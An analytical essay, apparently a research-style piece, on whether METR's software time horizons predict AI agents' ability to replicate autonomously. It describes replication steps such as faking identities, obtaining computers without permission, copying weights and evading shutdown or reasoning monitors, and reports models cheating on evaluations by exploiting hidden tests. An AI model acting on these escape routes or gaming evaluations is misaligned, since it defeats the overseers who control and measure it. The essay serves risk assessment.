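# Do AI Time Horizons on Software Tasks Predict Performance on Real-World Replication Tasks?

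## Time horizons and the steps of autonomous replication

A time horizon measures an AI agent's ability in human working time. An agent with a two-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. An agent here is a language model with tools that let it run commands, edit files and keep working on a problem without a person directing each action. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, introduced the measure in March 2025 and has since published time horizons for more than thirty models. Almost all the tasks used to estimate them come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

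Autonomous replication means that an AI agent keeps itself running and sets up further copies of itself without human support. The agent would have to write some software, but it would also have to get money, pass identity checks, rent computers and evade people trying to switch it off, which are not software tasks in the ordinary sense. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which defined the time horizon, lists self-replication outside human control among the dangerous actions that make agents' abilities worth measuring. Whether a time horizon measured on software tasks predicts success at replication depends a good deal on what the time horizon is and how METR calculates it.

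### From timed people to a curve

METR bases a task's length on how long people take to complete it. For the 2025 paper, it collected more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. Most came from contractors with about five years' experience in software, machine learning or security. They worked in the same environment that the agents would use, with their screens recorded, and METR paid them extra for finishing and for finishing fast. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts (the *n*th root of the product of *n* times), which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. If nobody finished a task, a researcher estimates its length.

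Next, each agent attempts each task several times, about eight in the 2025 paper, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *p* is the probability that the agent succeeds and *t* is the human time for the task. The fit gives each agent a 50% time horizon, *h*, and a slope, β, which sets how fast the odds of success fall as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero, so *p* is σ(0), or one half.

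Suppose an agent has a horizon of 60 minutes and β = 0.6, with logarithms taken to base 2. Each doubling of task length then multiplies the odds of success by e<sup>−0.6</sup>, or about 0.55.

| Human time for the task | Probability of success |
|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 86% |
| 15 minutes | 77% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 4 hours | 23% |
| 8 hours | 14% |

To find the 80% horizon, set σ(x) = 0.8, which requires x = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. Then log₂(h/t) = 1.39/0.6 ≈ 2.31, and h/t = 2<sup>2.31</sup> ≈ 5. So the agent manages 80% on tasks of about 12 minutes, a fifth of its headline horizon. That is typical of the models in the 2025 paper, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. (The same calculation appears with natural logarithms in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), where the slope in this example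 would be 0.87 rather than 0.6.)

The slope of the fitted curve determines the gap between a model's 50% and 80% horizons. For Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2026, the figures in METR's analysis imply an 80% horizon of roughly 70 minutes, about a tenth of its 50% horizon of 12 hours. The gap is this wide partly because agents occasionally fail trivial tasks. The curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled.

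The current task suite cannot measure horizons at higher reliability levels. The example curve gives a 99% horizon of about 18 seconds, but that figure is too uncertain to use. In a note on the measure's limits, METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, which is more than the whole suite contains.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks in human hours, though people often read it as the time an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% is an average success rate across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it posts new measurements, breaks down how OpenAI's GPT-5 did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time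 on around a third of them, failed every time on around a third, and had mixed results on the rest. An average of one half can therefore include many tasks that the agent cannot do. If the steps of replication resemble those tasks, the average does not show whether an agent can complete a particular step.

METR measures time horizons in hours of work by contractors who are new to each task. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real issues from one of METR's own code repositories, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would have predicted. A 12-hour horizon is therefore closer to 12 hours of a new hire's work than to 12 hours of an expert's work on a familiar project.

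### The tasks, and what they lack

The 2025 paper used 170 tasks from three suites. The largest, HCAST, contributed 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, security and general reasoning, which take a person from one minute to 30 hours. In the shortest, an agent looks up a fact on Wikipedia. In a task of about an hour, it writes a script to convert data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. In an eight-hour task, it speeds up a program for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for a graphics processor. RE-Bench contributed seven machine learning research problems, each set at eight hours. The remaining 66 tasks, known as SWAA, are single decisions that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password. METR wrote these to place models as weak as GPT-2 on the same scale.

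METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks: 157 from HCAST, 5 from RE-Bench and the same 66 short tasks. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Only 5 of those 31 lengths were measured by timing people. The rest are estimates, and METR estimates that one in five of these differs from the true length by more than a factor of four.

An agent can solve every HCAST task by editing text in a command-line shell, without using a mouse or a graphical interface. Kwa and colleagues state that no task involves another autonomous agent, and according to METR's note, none involves a back-and-forth with a human. The closest the 2025 suite comes to including an opponent is five tasks in which the agent writes code that must hold up against an adversary. Few tasks carry a penalty for a single mistake. The environment mostly stays the same until the agent changes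 it, and every task needs an answer that a program can check, because a program does the scoring. METR counts features of this kind in a "messiness" score. Agents succeed less often on messier tasks, but the trend is similar.

These choices are reasonable for a benchmark, because timing people for hundreds of hours is expensive, and many of those hours are wasted when a single mistake can ruin a task. But they leave the suite with the least coverage of human contact, graphical interfaces and irreversible errors, which much of the work of replication would involve.

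### The horizons so far

On the Time Horizon 1.1 suite, Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes. The minutes mean nothing. METR's 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out. The point estimate also moves with choices that a sensible analyst could make either way:

- If METR leaves out the tasks it has made public, the horizon drops to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost the whole drop comes from the RE-Bench tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate. A handful of tasks is still worth nearly five hours of horizon.
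- A rough correction for errors in the task lengths gives 7 hours 38 minutes. The longest tasks in a noisy set are disproportionately ones whose length somebody overestimated, and that inflates the horizons of the strongest models.
- Both adjustments together give 5 hours 20 minutes.

For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's next model up, METR reported only a lower bound on the time horizon, "at least 16 hours". Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which relays a report by the technology site The Decoder, gives the interval as 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite are 16 hours or longer. METR added the model to its page on 8 May 2026 with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the suite as nearly saturated.

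Cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made its time horizon hard to measure. In its predeployment evaluation of the model in June, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with its standard agent setup. In one task the model packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. An analyst can count such a run as a failure, count it as a success, or discard it, and each rule yields a different horizon from the same behaviour. METR judged that the result depends heavily on how it detects and treats cheating, so a horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol means little without the rule used to calculate it. Cheating also complicates the link to replication, because getting around a restriction is arguably closer to what an agent would need to evade human controls than the assigned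 task is.

METR has since changed what it tests. Its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026), used five tasks chosen for their relevance to AI research, including a low-budget version of a contest to train a small language model quickly and an exercise in rating conceptual arguments. A larger update followed on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds tasks far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models did worse on work that required judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The longer tasks should help with the ceiling, but the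 new work concerns how far AI can speed up AI research, which doesn't require replication steps such as opening a bank account.

METR expresses the speed of growth as a doubling time, the calendar time in which the best measured horizon doubles. The 2025 paper put it at 207 days, about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. On the larger suite, it is 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Those three figures predate a March 2026 correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the shorter two are probably a little too short. The four-month doubling time that Newsroom America attributes to the original plot fits the trend since 2023; the original paper's figure was seven months.

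The pace appears to have picked up further. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) covers a METR report of 5 November, for which METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. METR concluded that by October, Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR cautions that the estimate may overstate the real improvement because the index behind it consists of tasks that are easy to verify.

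Kwa and colleagues reasonably trust the trend more than any one model's horizon. If the suite contains unusually easy tasks, every model's horizon comes out too high by a similar factor, and the growth from one model to the next hardly changes. But a doubling may still be harder to achieve at some horizons than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Many of the errands involved in replication, such as signing up for a service or paying a bill, would take a person between 2 and 30 minutes. Even for software tasks, human time in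 that range is a poor guide to how hard a task is for an agent.

### What replication would take

In November 2024, METR published a threat model for rogue replication, in which AI agents evade shutdown and acquire and keep the resources to operate independently of humans. An agent would have to complete several steps to do this.

1. **Money.** Computing costs money for as long as the agent runs. The agent could earn it by honest work, or take it by fraud or theft, and each of these involves a customer, an employer or a victim.
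2. **Identity checks.** Banks, payment firms and some cloud providers verify who a customer is before they open an account, a procedure known as "know your customer" or KYC. A person with a passport can be through it in minutes. An agent has no passport, so it would have to borrow or fake an identity, recruit a human, or find providers that do not check.
3. **Cloud accounts.** With money and some form of identity, the agent could rent computers. Signing up usually means web pages, confirmation codes and a payment method. Once the machine is running, the work goes back to the command line.
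4. **Running copies.** One way is to copy the model's weights, the very large files of numbers that make up the model, onto hardware the agent controls. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay on agents that spread by another route, calls this challenging for current models, partly because of the size of the files. In the other route the agent copies only its own instructions, memory and supporting code, and each copy goes on calling a commercial model over the internet. That is far easier to do, and it leaves the company that serves the model able to cut the copies off.
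5. **Avoiding shutdown.** Cloud providers, banks, AI companies and the police would all have reasons to stop such an agent. This step has no end point, and it has opponents who adapt. Growth makes it harder, since a large population of agents is easier to notice than a small one.

Some of these steps resemble METR's tasks more than others do. Copying files to a rented server and starting a program there could pass for an HCAST task, unlike persuading a stranger to send money.

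The steps also differ in how much reliability they require, so the choice of a 50% threshold matters. Suppose an agent succeeds in opening an account on 30% of tries. If the tries are independent, five of them give it an 83% chance of opening at least one account, which may be all it needs, though a competent fraud team would try to make sure they are not independent. But if the agent has an 80% chance of avoiding a shutdown each month, its chance of lasting a year is only 7%. A software horizon at 50% success might be a fair guide to steps the agent can retry, but greatly overstate its ability on steps where it must succeed every time.

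### Level and rate

Two separate things might carry over from software tasks to these steps: how well agents perform at a given date (the level) and how fast they improve (the rate).

If a model's time horizon were the same on replication tasks as on software tasks, METR's curve could be used to predict its success rate on each step. For a sign-up that takes a person 20 minutes, the curve gives Opus 4.6 a success rate of about 89%, based on its 12-hour horizon and the shallow slope worked out above. An evaluator can test this prediction by timing some people on the sign-up and then having the agent try it.

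Horizons on replication steps could grow at the same rate as software horizons even if they are much shorter. Suppose they are 50 times shorter, a gap of 5.6 doublings. Replication would then trail software by a little under two years if both double every four months, or a little over three years if both double every seven. One could still predict replication horizons from the software trend by allowing for this fixed delay. The factor of 50 is in line with METR's estimate that horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. If replication horizons instead took eight months to double while software horizons took four, the gap would grow to a factor of 400 within two years, and the software trend would become less accurate as a guide to replication with each new model.

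The levels could also match at one date and then diverge, in which case a test on today's models would look accurate but fail on later ones. Or neither the level nor the trend might carry over from software tasks to replication tasks. This is most likely for identity checks, because what stops the agent there may have nothing to do with how long the check takes a person.

OpenAI's internal figures show that agents can improve quickly at a company's work while their success rate still varies widely by type of task. *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Yet success stood at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The March rates were also lower than results on test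 tasks in the same field would suggest. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from the previous December, had a horizon of about six hours on METR's suite, which would suggest that agents of the time could do well over half of three-hour tasks, but in March OpenAI's agents did about a quarter. Some of that shortfall may be due to the difference between a contractor's hours and those of a researcher who knows the code.

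METR found a wider gap of this kind when it introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The best agents then had time horizons of about an hour on software tasks, but METR remarked that they could not reliably do remote executive assistance. That job consists largely of handling messages, bookings and other people's accounts, and it has more in common with the first three steps of replication than anything in HCAST does. However, this was a single observation of models from early 2025. Finding out whether the gap is closing would require a second comparison, on the same kind of task, with a later model.

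## The case that software horizons predict replication ability

A software horizon could help predict replication ability even if agents are much worse at replication than at software. If agents rarely do better in the real world than on benchmarks, the horizon is an upper bound, and a low enough horizon rules out replication. If replication ability reaches each level some fixed time after software ability does, today's horizon predicts later replication ability. And if an agent could get computers through software skill alone, without dealing with banks or identity checks, software tasks would measure the relevant skill directly.

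METR has used the ceiling argument in published safety assessments, with a dated numerical forecast that one can now compare with what happened.

### Horizons as a ceiling

METR evaluated GPT-5 before its release in August 2025 and concluded that, unless the trend broke dramatically, further incremental development was very unlikely to produce either of two dangers: rogue replication, or AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times faster. METR defined "incremental" as an improvement no bigger than the one from o3, an earlier OpenAI model, to GPT-5. This was partly circular, because the definition limited how capable the next model could be. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025, METR therefore asked what OpenAI's models could do after six more months of ordinary progress.

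The forecast took four steps:

1. METR measured the new model's 50% horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. GPT-5 had managed 2 hours 17 minutes, so the new model was on trend.
2. OpenAI might have had an equally capable model running internally for some time. To allow for this, METR moved the starting point of the projection 60 days into the past.
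3. METR resampled its data many times, a technique called bootstrapping. Each resample gave a slightly different horizon for the model and a slightly different growth rate for OpenAI's models, and METR projected each pair forward.
4. For each future date, METR took the 97.5th percentile of these projections. For April 2026, that came to 13 hours 25 minutes.

A simpler calculation shows how cautious this estimate was. April 2026 is about seven months after the shifted starting point, so 2 hours 42 minutes grows to 5 hours 24 minutes with a seven-month doubling time, or to about 9 hours with a four-month doubling time. The remaining increase to 13 hours 25 minutes comes from allowing for both a longer true horizon and faster growth. The 60-day shift alone adds about 40% if horizons double every four months.

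METR believed that most reasonable extrapolations of the trend would stay under 20 hours, and it said that confidential information from OpenAI supported that bound. It judged that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short for rogue replication.

That judgement requires linking benchmark hours to real-world work. METR first considered software, where agents within the bound would still fail at least half the time on projects such as rebuilding a Flash game from playing it, or setting up a language model service that keeps running when hardware fails. Their 80% horizon would be about a quarter as long as their 50% horizon, so they would also fail more than a fifth of the time on day-long tasks.

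METR then argued that agents do worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks like its own. Agents that could solve many hour-long coding problems had made catastrophic errors in stocking a vending machine and in organizing a simple party. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a randomized trial in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had sped them up. It also reports that when METR gave an agent a few of the trial's tasks, the agent's code often passed every automated test but very rarely passed a human review. A replicating agent would also have fraud teams and the police working against it, so it would need to be even more reliable. METR therefore considered rogue replication by OpenAI's on-trend agents very unlikely over the six months.

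This argument is attractive because it assumes only that agents are no better at replication than at software. They need not be equally good at both, and nobody has to know how large the difference is. A ceiling that is too high is also the safer error, because it leads an evaluator to worry too early.

But a measured horizon can also be too low to serve as a ceiling. A model might deliberately do badly on the test. METR looked for signs of this in 81 transcripts with visible reasoning and found none. It also relied on OpenAI's statements that training had not encouraged the model to hide relevant information, which METR did not independently verify. The scoring rules matter as well. METR counted cheating as failure, and counting it as success would have raised the horizon to 3 hours 50 minutes. Dropping seven faulty tasks as well would have raised it to 5 hours 15 minutes. METR thought the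 last figure was still "far from concerning". Yet if the April projection grows in proportion, it becomes about 19 hours in the first case and 26 in the second. (The second is less bad than it looks, because dropping the faulty tasks lengthened GPT-5's horizon by the same percentage. Part of the increase is a change of scale.)

METR's evidence for the ceiling also comes from activities that agents happened to be bad at. They may be good at some parts of replication. For example, a language model needs only minutes to write several hundred tailored messages that might take a person days, although the recipients may not reply, let alone pay.

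The main limitation, though, is that a software horizon sets only an upper limit on replication ability. A 2-hour horizon can support the claim that agents cannot replicate, but a 40-hour horizon doesn't support the claim that they can. METR explained why it considered 20 hours too little but did not say what horizon would be enough, so the argument can't be used to predict when replication should become possible.

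### The forecast against 2026

METR's projection used the growth rates of OpenAI's models and applied only to OpenAI. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* dates METR's test of Claude Mythos Preview, which had a horizon of at least 16 hours, to March. So another company's model had passed 13 hours 25 minutes by the end of March, and 20 hours was well within the uncertainty around its horizon. These results don't refute METR's forecast, but within four months they gave reason to doubt that 20 hours was a limit for AI agents in general.

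The measured time horizons of OpenAI's models depend on how one treats cheating. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* reports that GPT-5.4, which METR tested in April, has a time horizon of 5.7 hours under the standard rule and 13 hours if exploits count as successes. The article is labeled "AI-generated", so its figures deserve less trust than METR's own. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) reports 11.3 hours under the standard rule and more than 270 hours if exploits count as successes.

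| OpenAI model | Cheating counts as failure | Cheating counts as success | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | 2.7 hours | 3.8 hours | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.4 (April 2026) | 5.7 hours | 13 hours | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | 11.3 hours | over 270 hours | over 24 |

The forecast held comfortably under the standard rule. Even GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was below 13 hours 25 minutes. The model's evaluation appeared on 26 June, after the six months had ended, but under METR's 60-day allowance, OpenAI could have had a comparable model in late April.

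Under the lenient rule, GPT-5.4 was just below the projection, and GPT-5.6 Sol far exceeded the 20-hour bound. There is a good case for using the lenient rule to set a ceiling, because a ceiling should err on the high side and an agent trying to escape human control would have no reason to respect the rules of a task. But METR doesn't consider any of the GPT-5.6 Sol values robust. A third option, excluding the runs with cheating, gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than five years of full-time work, which is too high to be a useful bound.

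In November, the choice of rule changed the horizon by less than half, but by June it changed the horizon by a factor of more than 24. METR therefore had to rely on OpenAI's results on other benchmarks and the long-run trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art on software and research tasks.

The comparison is also flawed because METR changed its task suite in January 2026. The effect on any one model seems modest. According to the forum post *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon rose 11%, from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. The estimated doubling time since 2023 changed more, falling from 165 days to 131, so a forecast on the new suite would probably have been somewhat higher.

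It is also unclear whether the old suite could have measured the horizon METR projected, which was close to the suite's estimated limit. METR had estimated that limit by scoring a hypothetical agent that matched the best result any real agent had achieved on each task. That agent's horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks.

### Whether METR has revised its view of replication

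METR does not seem to have directly updated its November conclusion on rogue replication. As of late October 2026, its *Featured Research* page listed seven risk assessments published after the report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and none had rogue replication in its title. In June, METR wrote that capability still limited catastrophic loss-of-control risk, which covers more than replication, more than alignment did. Its specific conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol were about automating AI research.

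The nearest thing to an update is METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents that these companies used internally could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents operate without anyone knowing about it or allowing it, and they may also have had a reason to try. METR also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

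A rogue deployment inside an AI company differs from replication outside it. The agents are already running on the company's computers, so they don't need money or a bank account, but the company also controls the hardware and can inspect it. Still, the finding is relevant to the ceiling. By then, METR reported, agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. On MirrorCode, a benchmark METR built with the research group Epoch AI, agents recreated complex programs without seeing the source code, including some that would take a person weeks. In November, METR had listed rebuilding a Flash game among the things that would still be uncertain at a 20-hour horizon.

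Agents had gone well past 20 hours on at least some software tasks, but METR still judged them unable to sustain a rogue deployment against determined opposition. It found them significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and modelling adversaries. This supports treating the horizon as an upper limit, and suggests that passing 20 hours did not indicate that replication had become feasible. METR broadened its method accordingly. In November it had put most of the weight on a single projected horizon, but for the May report it used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information from the companies.

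### A constant lag

The ceiling argument leaves open how far replication ability is below software ability. The next argument tries to turn that distance into a delay. If the replication horizon is always *k* times shorter and both horizons double every *T* months, replication trails software by a fixed time:

$$\text{delay} = T \log_2 k$$

A gap of 50 therefore means a delay of roughly two to three years, and other gaps work out as follows.

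| How many times shorter (*k*) | Doublings behind | Delay if *T* = 4 months | Delay if *T* = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 13.3 months | 23.3 months |
| 50 | 5.6 | 22.6 months | 39.5 months |
| 100 | 6.6 | 26.6 months | 46.5 months |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 39.9 months | 69.8 months |

The delay grows with the logarithm of *k*, so raising *k* from 10 to 1,000 makes agents a hundred times worse at replication but only triples the delay. This low sensitivity is useful because any value of *k* for replication is a guess. Even the 50 comes from computer use, which is only one part of replication.

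If *k* is 50, Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 12-hour software horizon in February 2026, would have a replication horizon of about 14 minutes. With the same *k*, the best agents would reach a 12-hour replication horizon around the start of 2028 if horizons double every four months, or by about the middle of 2029 if they double every seven. On this argument, agents would fail at nearly every replication task today, so an evaluator who saw that result could take little long-term comfort from it.

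Kwa and colleagues make the same point about software with a worked example. They start from OpenAI's o1, which had a 39-minute horizon, and ask when AI will reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. That takes about eight doublings, or 4.8 years at 218 days each. If o1's true horizon were half as long, one more doubling would be needed, which would add 0.6 years. Doubling the doubling time would add another 4.8 years. o1's measured horizon would have to be about 250 times too high to cause the same delay.

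So the argument can hold despite a large error in the level, but hardly any in the rate, and the main question is whether the rates match. There are some reasons to expect that they do. The same general-purpose models attempt both kinds of task, so more computing power or better training should help with both. Models also tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73 in the 2025 paper, which fits the idea that tasks have roughly the same order of difficulty for every model, and that each new model can do harder ones. METR found similar trends on the messier and tidier halves of its suite. Across nine benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, robotics and computer use, it also reports rates of improvement generally similar to the original seven-month doubling time.

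The main reply is that AI may be improving unusually fast at software for reasons that don't apply to replication. Kwa and colleagues suggest that growth since 2024 could come from training models to act as agents by rewarding successful outcomes. Such training requires a way to check the outcome. A program can check whether code passes its tests thousands of times a day, but it takes six months to find out whether an account stays open that long while a fraud team monitors it. If the recent acceleration comes mostly from training on outcomes that can be checked quickly, the time horizon for software could be doubling every four months while the horizon for replication still takes closer to seven.

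The delay then depends on the slower rate. Write *T*<sub>S</sub> for the software doubling time and *T*<sub>R</sub> for the replication one. If the software horizon reaches some length *t* months from now, replication reaches the same length after a delay of

$$T_R \log_2 k + t\left(\frac{T_R}{T_S} - 1\right)$$

The second term is zero when the rates match. With *T*<sub>S</sub> = 4, *T*<sub>R</sub> = 7 and *k* = 50, the delay starts at about 39 months and grows by nine months for every further year of software progress. A forecast that assumed a constant lag of 23 months would be 16 months too early at first, and its error would grow over time.

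The ratio between horizons on two sets of tasks can change even when both sets are software. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs from open-source projects, they got a doubling time of around 70 days, against 143 days for 2024 models on their own tasks. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon 7.8 times longer on METR's tasks than on SWE-bench. For o1, released later the same year, the ratio was 0.8. Someone who had measured *k* with Claude 3 Opus and assumed it was fixed would have expected o1's horizon to be three doublings shorter on SWE-bench than on METR's tasks, when it was actually longer.

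Kwa and colleagues think that errors in the human times explain much of this. The SWE-bench labels were estimates of how long an engineer who already knew the code would need. On four bugs labelled as taking under 15 minutes, METR's contractors needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Labels that are too short for the easy tasks make weak models look weaker than they are, which exaggerates the growth from one model to the next. The same could happen with replication steps. A sign-up form might take ten minutes for someone who has the right documents and two days for someone who must first get them, so the choice of starting point would affect both *k* and the apparent rate.

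If a longer software horizon brings an agent no closer to passing identity checks, its ability to pass them does not lag behind its software ability by a constant amount. In that case, it matters whether the agent can avoid the checks altogether.

### Replication through software alone

An agent needs only one way of obtaining computers. If it could gain the use of them through technical skill alone, it would not need a bank account, an identity or a cloud contract for that purpose. Its weakness at getting those would then not matter, and its horizons on software and cybersecurity tasks would be the relevant ones.

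An agent's chance of obtaining computers is at least as high as its chance on its best single route. If the conventional route has four steps, each with an independent 50% chance of success, it works about 6% of the time. If a purely technical route works 20% of the time, the agent's overall chance is at least 20%, however badly it does on the conventional route. This argument gives a lower limit on replication ability, and the ceiling argument gives an upper limit. If both were right and the technical route covered everything that replication requires, the limits would be close together and software horizons would predict replication quite well.

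The best horizon for predicting replication ability is probably the one for cybersecurity, which has been much shorter than METR's general figure. *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (Peters, 2025) summarizes measurements that Peters made in June 2025 using METR's method on five sets of offensive security tasks. The best models had a 50% horizon of 6 minutes, and that horizon was doubling roughly every five months. On its own suite, METR measured a horizon of around 110 minutes for o3, one of the leading models of the time, which is about 18 times longer. The two figures come from different tasks and different ways of estimating human time, and SWE-bench shows how much such differences can distort a comparison. If the ratio were meaningful, offensive security would be about 21 months behind.

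The 6-minute figure was probably low even for 2025. Peters notes that the evaluations were single-shot, and an agent outside a test could often try again, though failed attempts might also alert a defender. The figure is certainly out of date now, since at a five-month doubling time, 6 minutes in June 2025 would have become about half an hour by June 2026. METR has since investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the hack is hard to reconcile with a half-hour horizon.

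The stronger reply is that the agent must also keep the computers it obtains. If it uses computers without permission, their owners will want to remove it once they discover it. In that respect, those computers are worse for the agent than a server it pays for. Avoiding the identity check makes it easier to get started, but may well make it harder to keep running in the months that follow.

METR's study of agents inside AI companies is a partial test of this. Those agents already had computers and had no paperwork to do, so software skill was much of what they needed to begin. METR found that they plausibly could begin, but were limited by their inability to stay hidden at scale or withstand a serious attempt at removal.

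An agent outside a company could find it easier to avoid monitoring, because its reasoning might go unread. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents for severe misbehaviour. Playing the part of the AI, the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately, so METR thought current models would find it very hard to do the same. A company serving a model can read the agent's reasoning, so an agent that still called a commercial model would not escape this kind of monitoring. An agent that ran its own copy on a distant server would escape it if the server's owner couldn't read its reasoning, which is probably the case.

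The software route therefore makes a fairly good case that technical horizons are relevant to how soon agents could start copies of themselves. How long those copies would last depends on people trying to find and remove them, and METR's horizon suite barely tests how agents perform against that kind of opposition.

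## The case that software horizons say little about replication ability

A sceptic can accept every time horizon METR has published and still doubt that any of them bears on replication. A horizon depends on both the model and the set of tasks, so it changes when the tasks do. Kwa and colleagues expect different horizons in fields such as mathematics research, computational biology and law. They also allow that their tasks are "perhaps" systematically different from the ones that matter for risk. The sceptic thinks replication differs enough from METR's tasks that software horizons fail to predict performance on it.

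### Different skills

Computers became superhuman at chess in 1997, at Go in 2016 and at poker between 2017 and 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* gives these dates as an example of how much AI performance can vary between similar tasks. All three are competitive games with fixed rules, but a forecaster in 1997 could not have worked out the other two dates from knowledge of chess programs alone.

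Epoch AI uses chess as an argument against the time horizon itself. It cites a calculation by Tamay Besiroglu that chess programs already had horizons of hours or days in the early 1990s, though it concedes that the conversion from chess ratings to human time is speculative. Anyone who judged AI in general by chess would have been badly wrong about what computers could do at the time, and software could be misleading in the same way.

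Epoch AI also asks why people still write their own emails, when most emails take less than an hour and the best model at the time had a one-hour horizon. Part of its answer is that the model lacks context, such as the writer's schedule, what they discussed with a colleague last week, or whether they want the job being offered. Real work depends on this kind of context. Lacking some of it wouldn't hold back a replicating agent, which has no employer whose wishes it must guess. But the people it deals with would still expect it to provide some background. A bank may ask where a deposit came from, and a client may ask for references.

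Even within software, the horizon is much shorter than the headline figure when it is measured at higher reliability and against people who know the codebase. Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is about 70 minutes of a contractor's time, which would be only 4 to 14 minutes of a maintainer's time at the ratio METR found on its own repository. That estimate is probably too low, because METR designed its time-horizon tasks to need little context, so an insider would have less of an advantage on them.

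Benchmark scores are the main evidence against a strict separation of skills. When Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models, the median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that account for most of the variation. The first such sum captured about half the variance, and the benchmarks that contributed most to it all had positive weights. If performance on replication steps is correlated with these benchmarks in the same way, models that are better at software should also be better at replication.

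Part of this correlation arises because a 2025 model will outscore a 2019 one on almost any test. Epoch AI warns that METR's horizons, which cover models from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, are especially prone to this effect. The benchmarks also fall under mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", so the correlation between them is not direct evidence about replication tasks involving bank accounts or shutdown.

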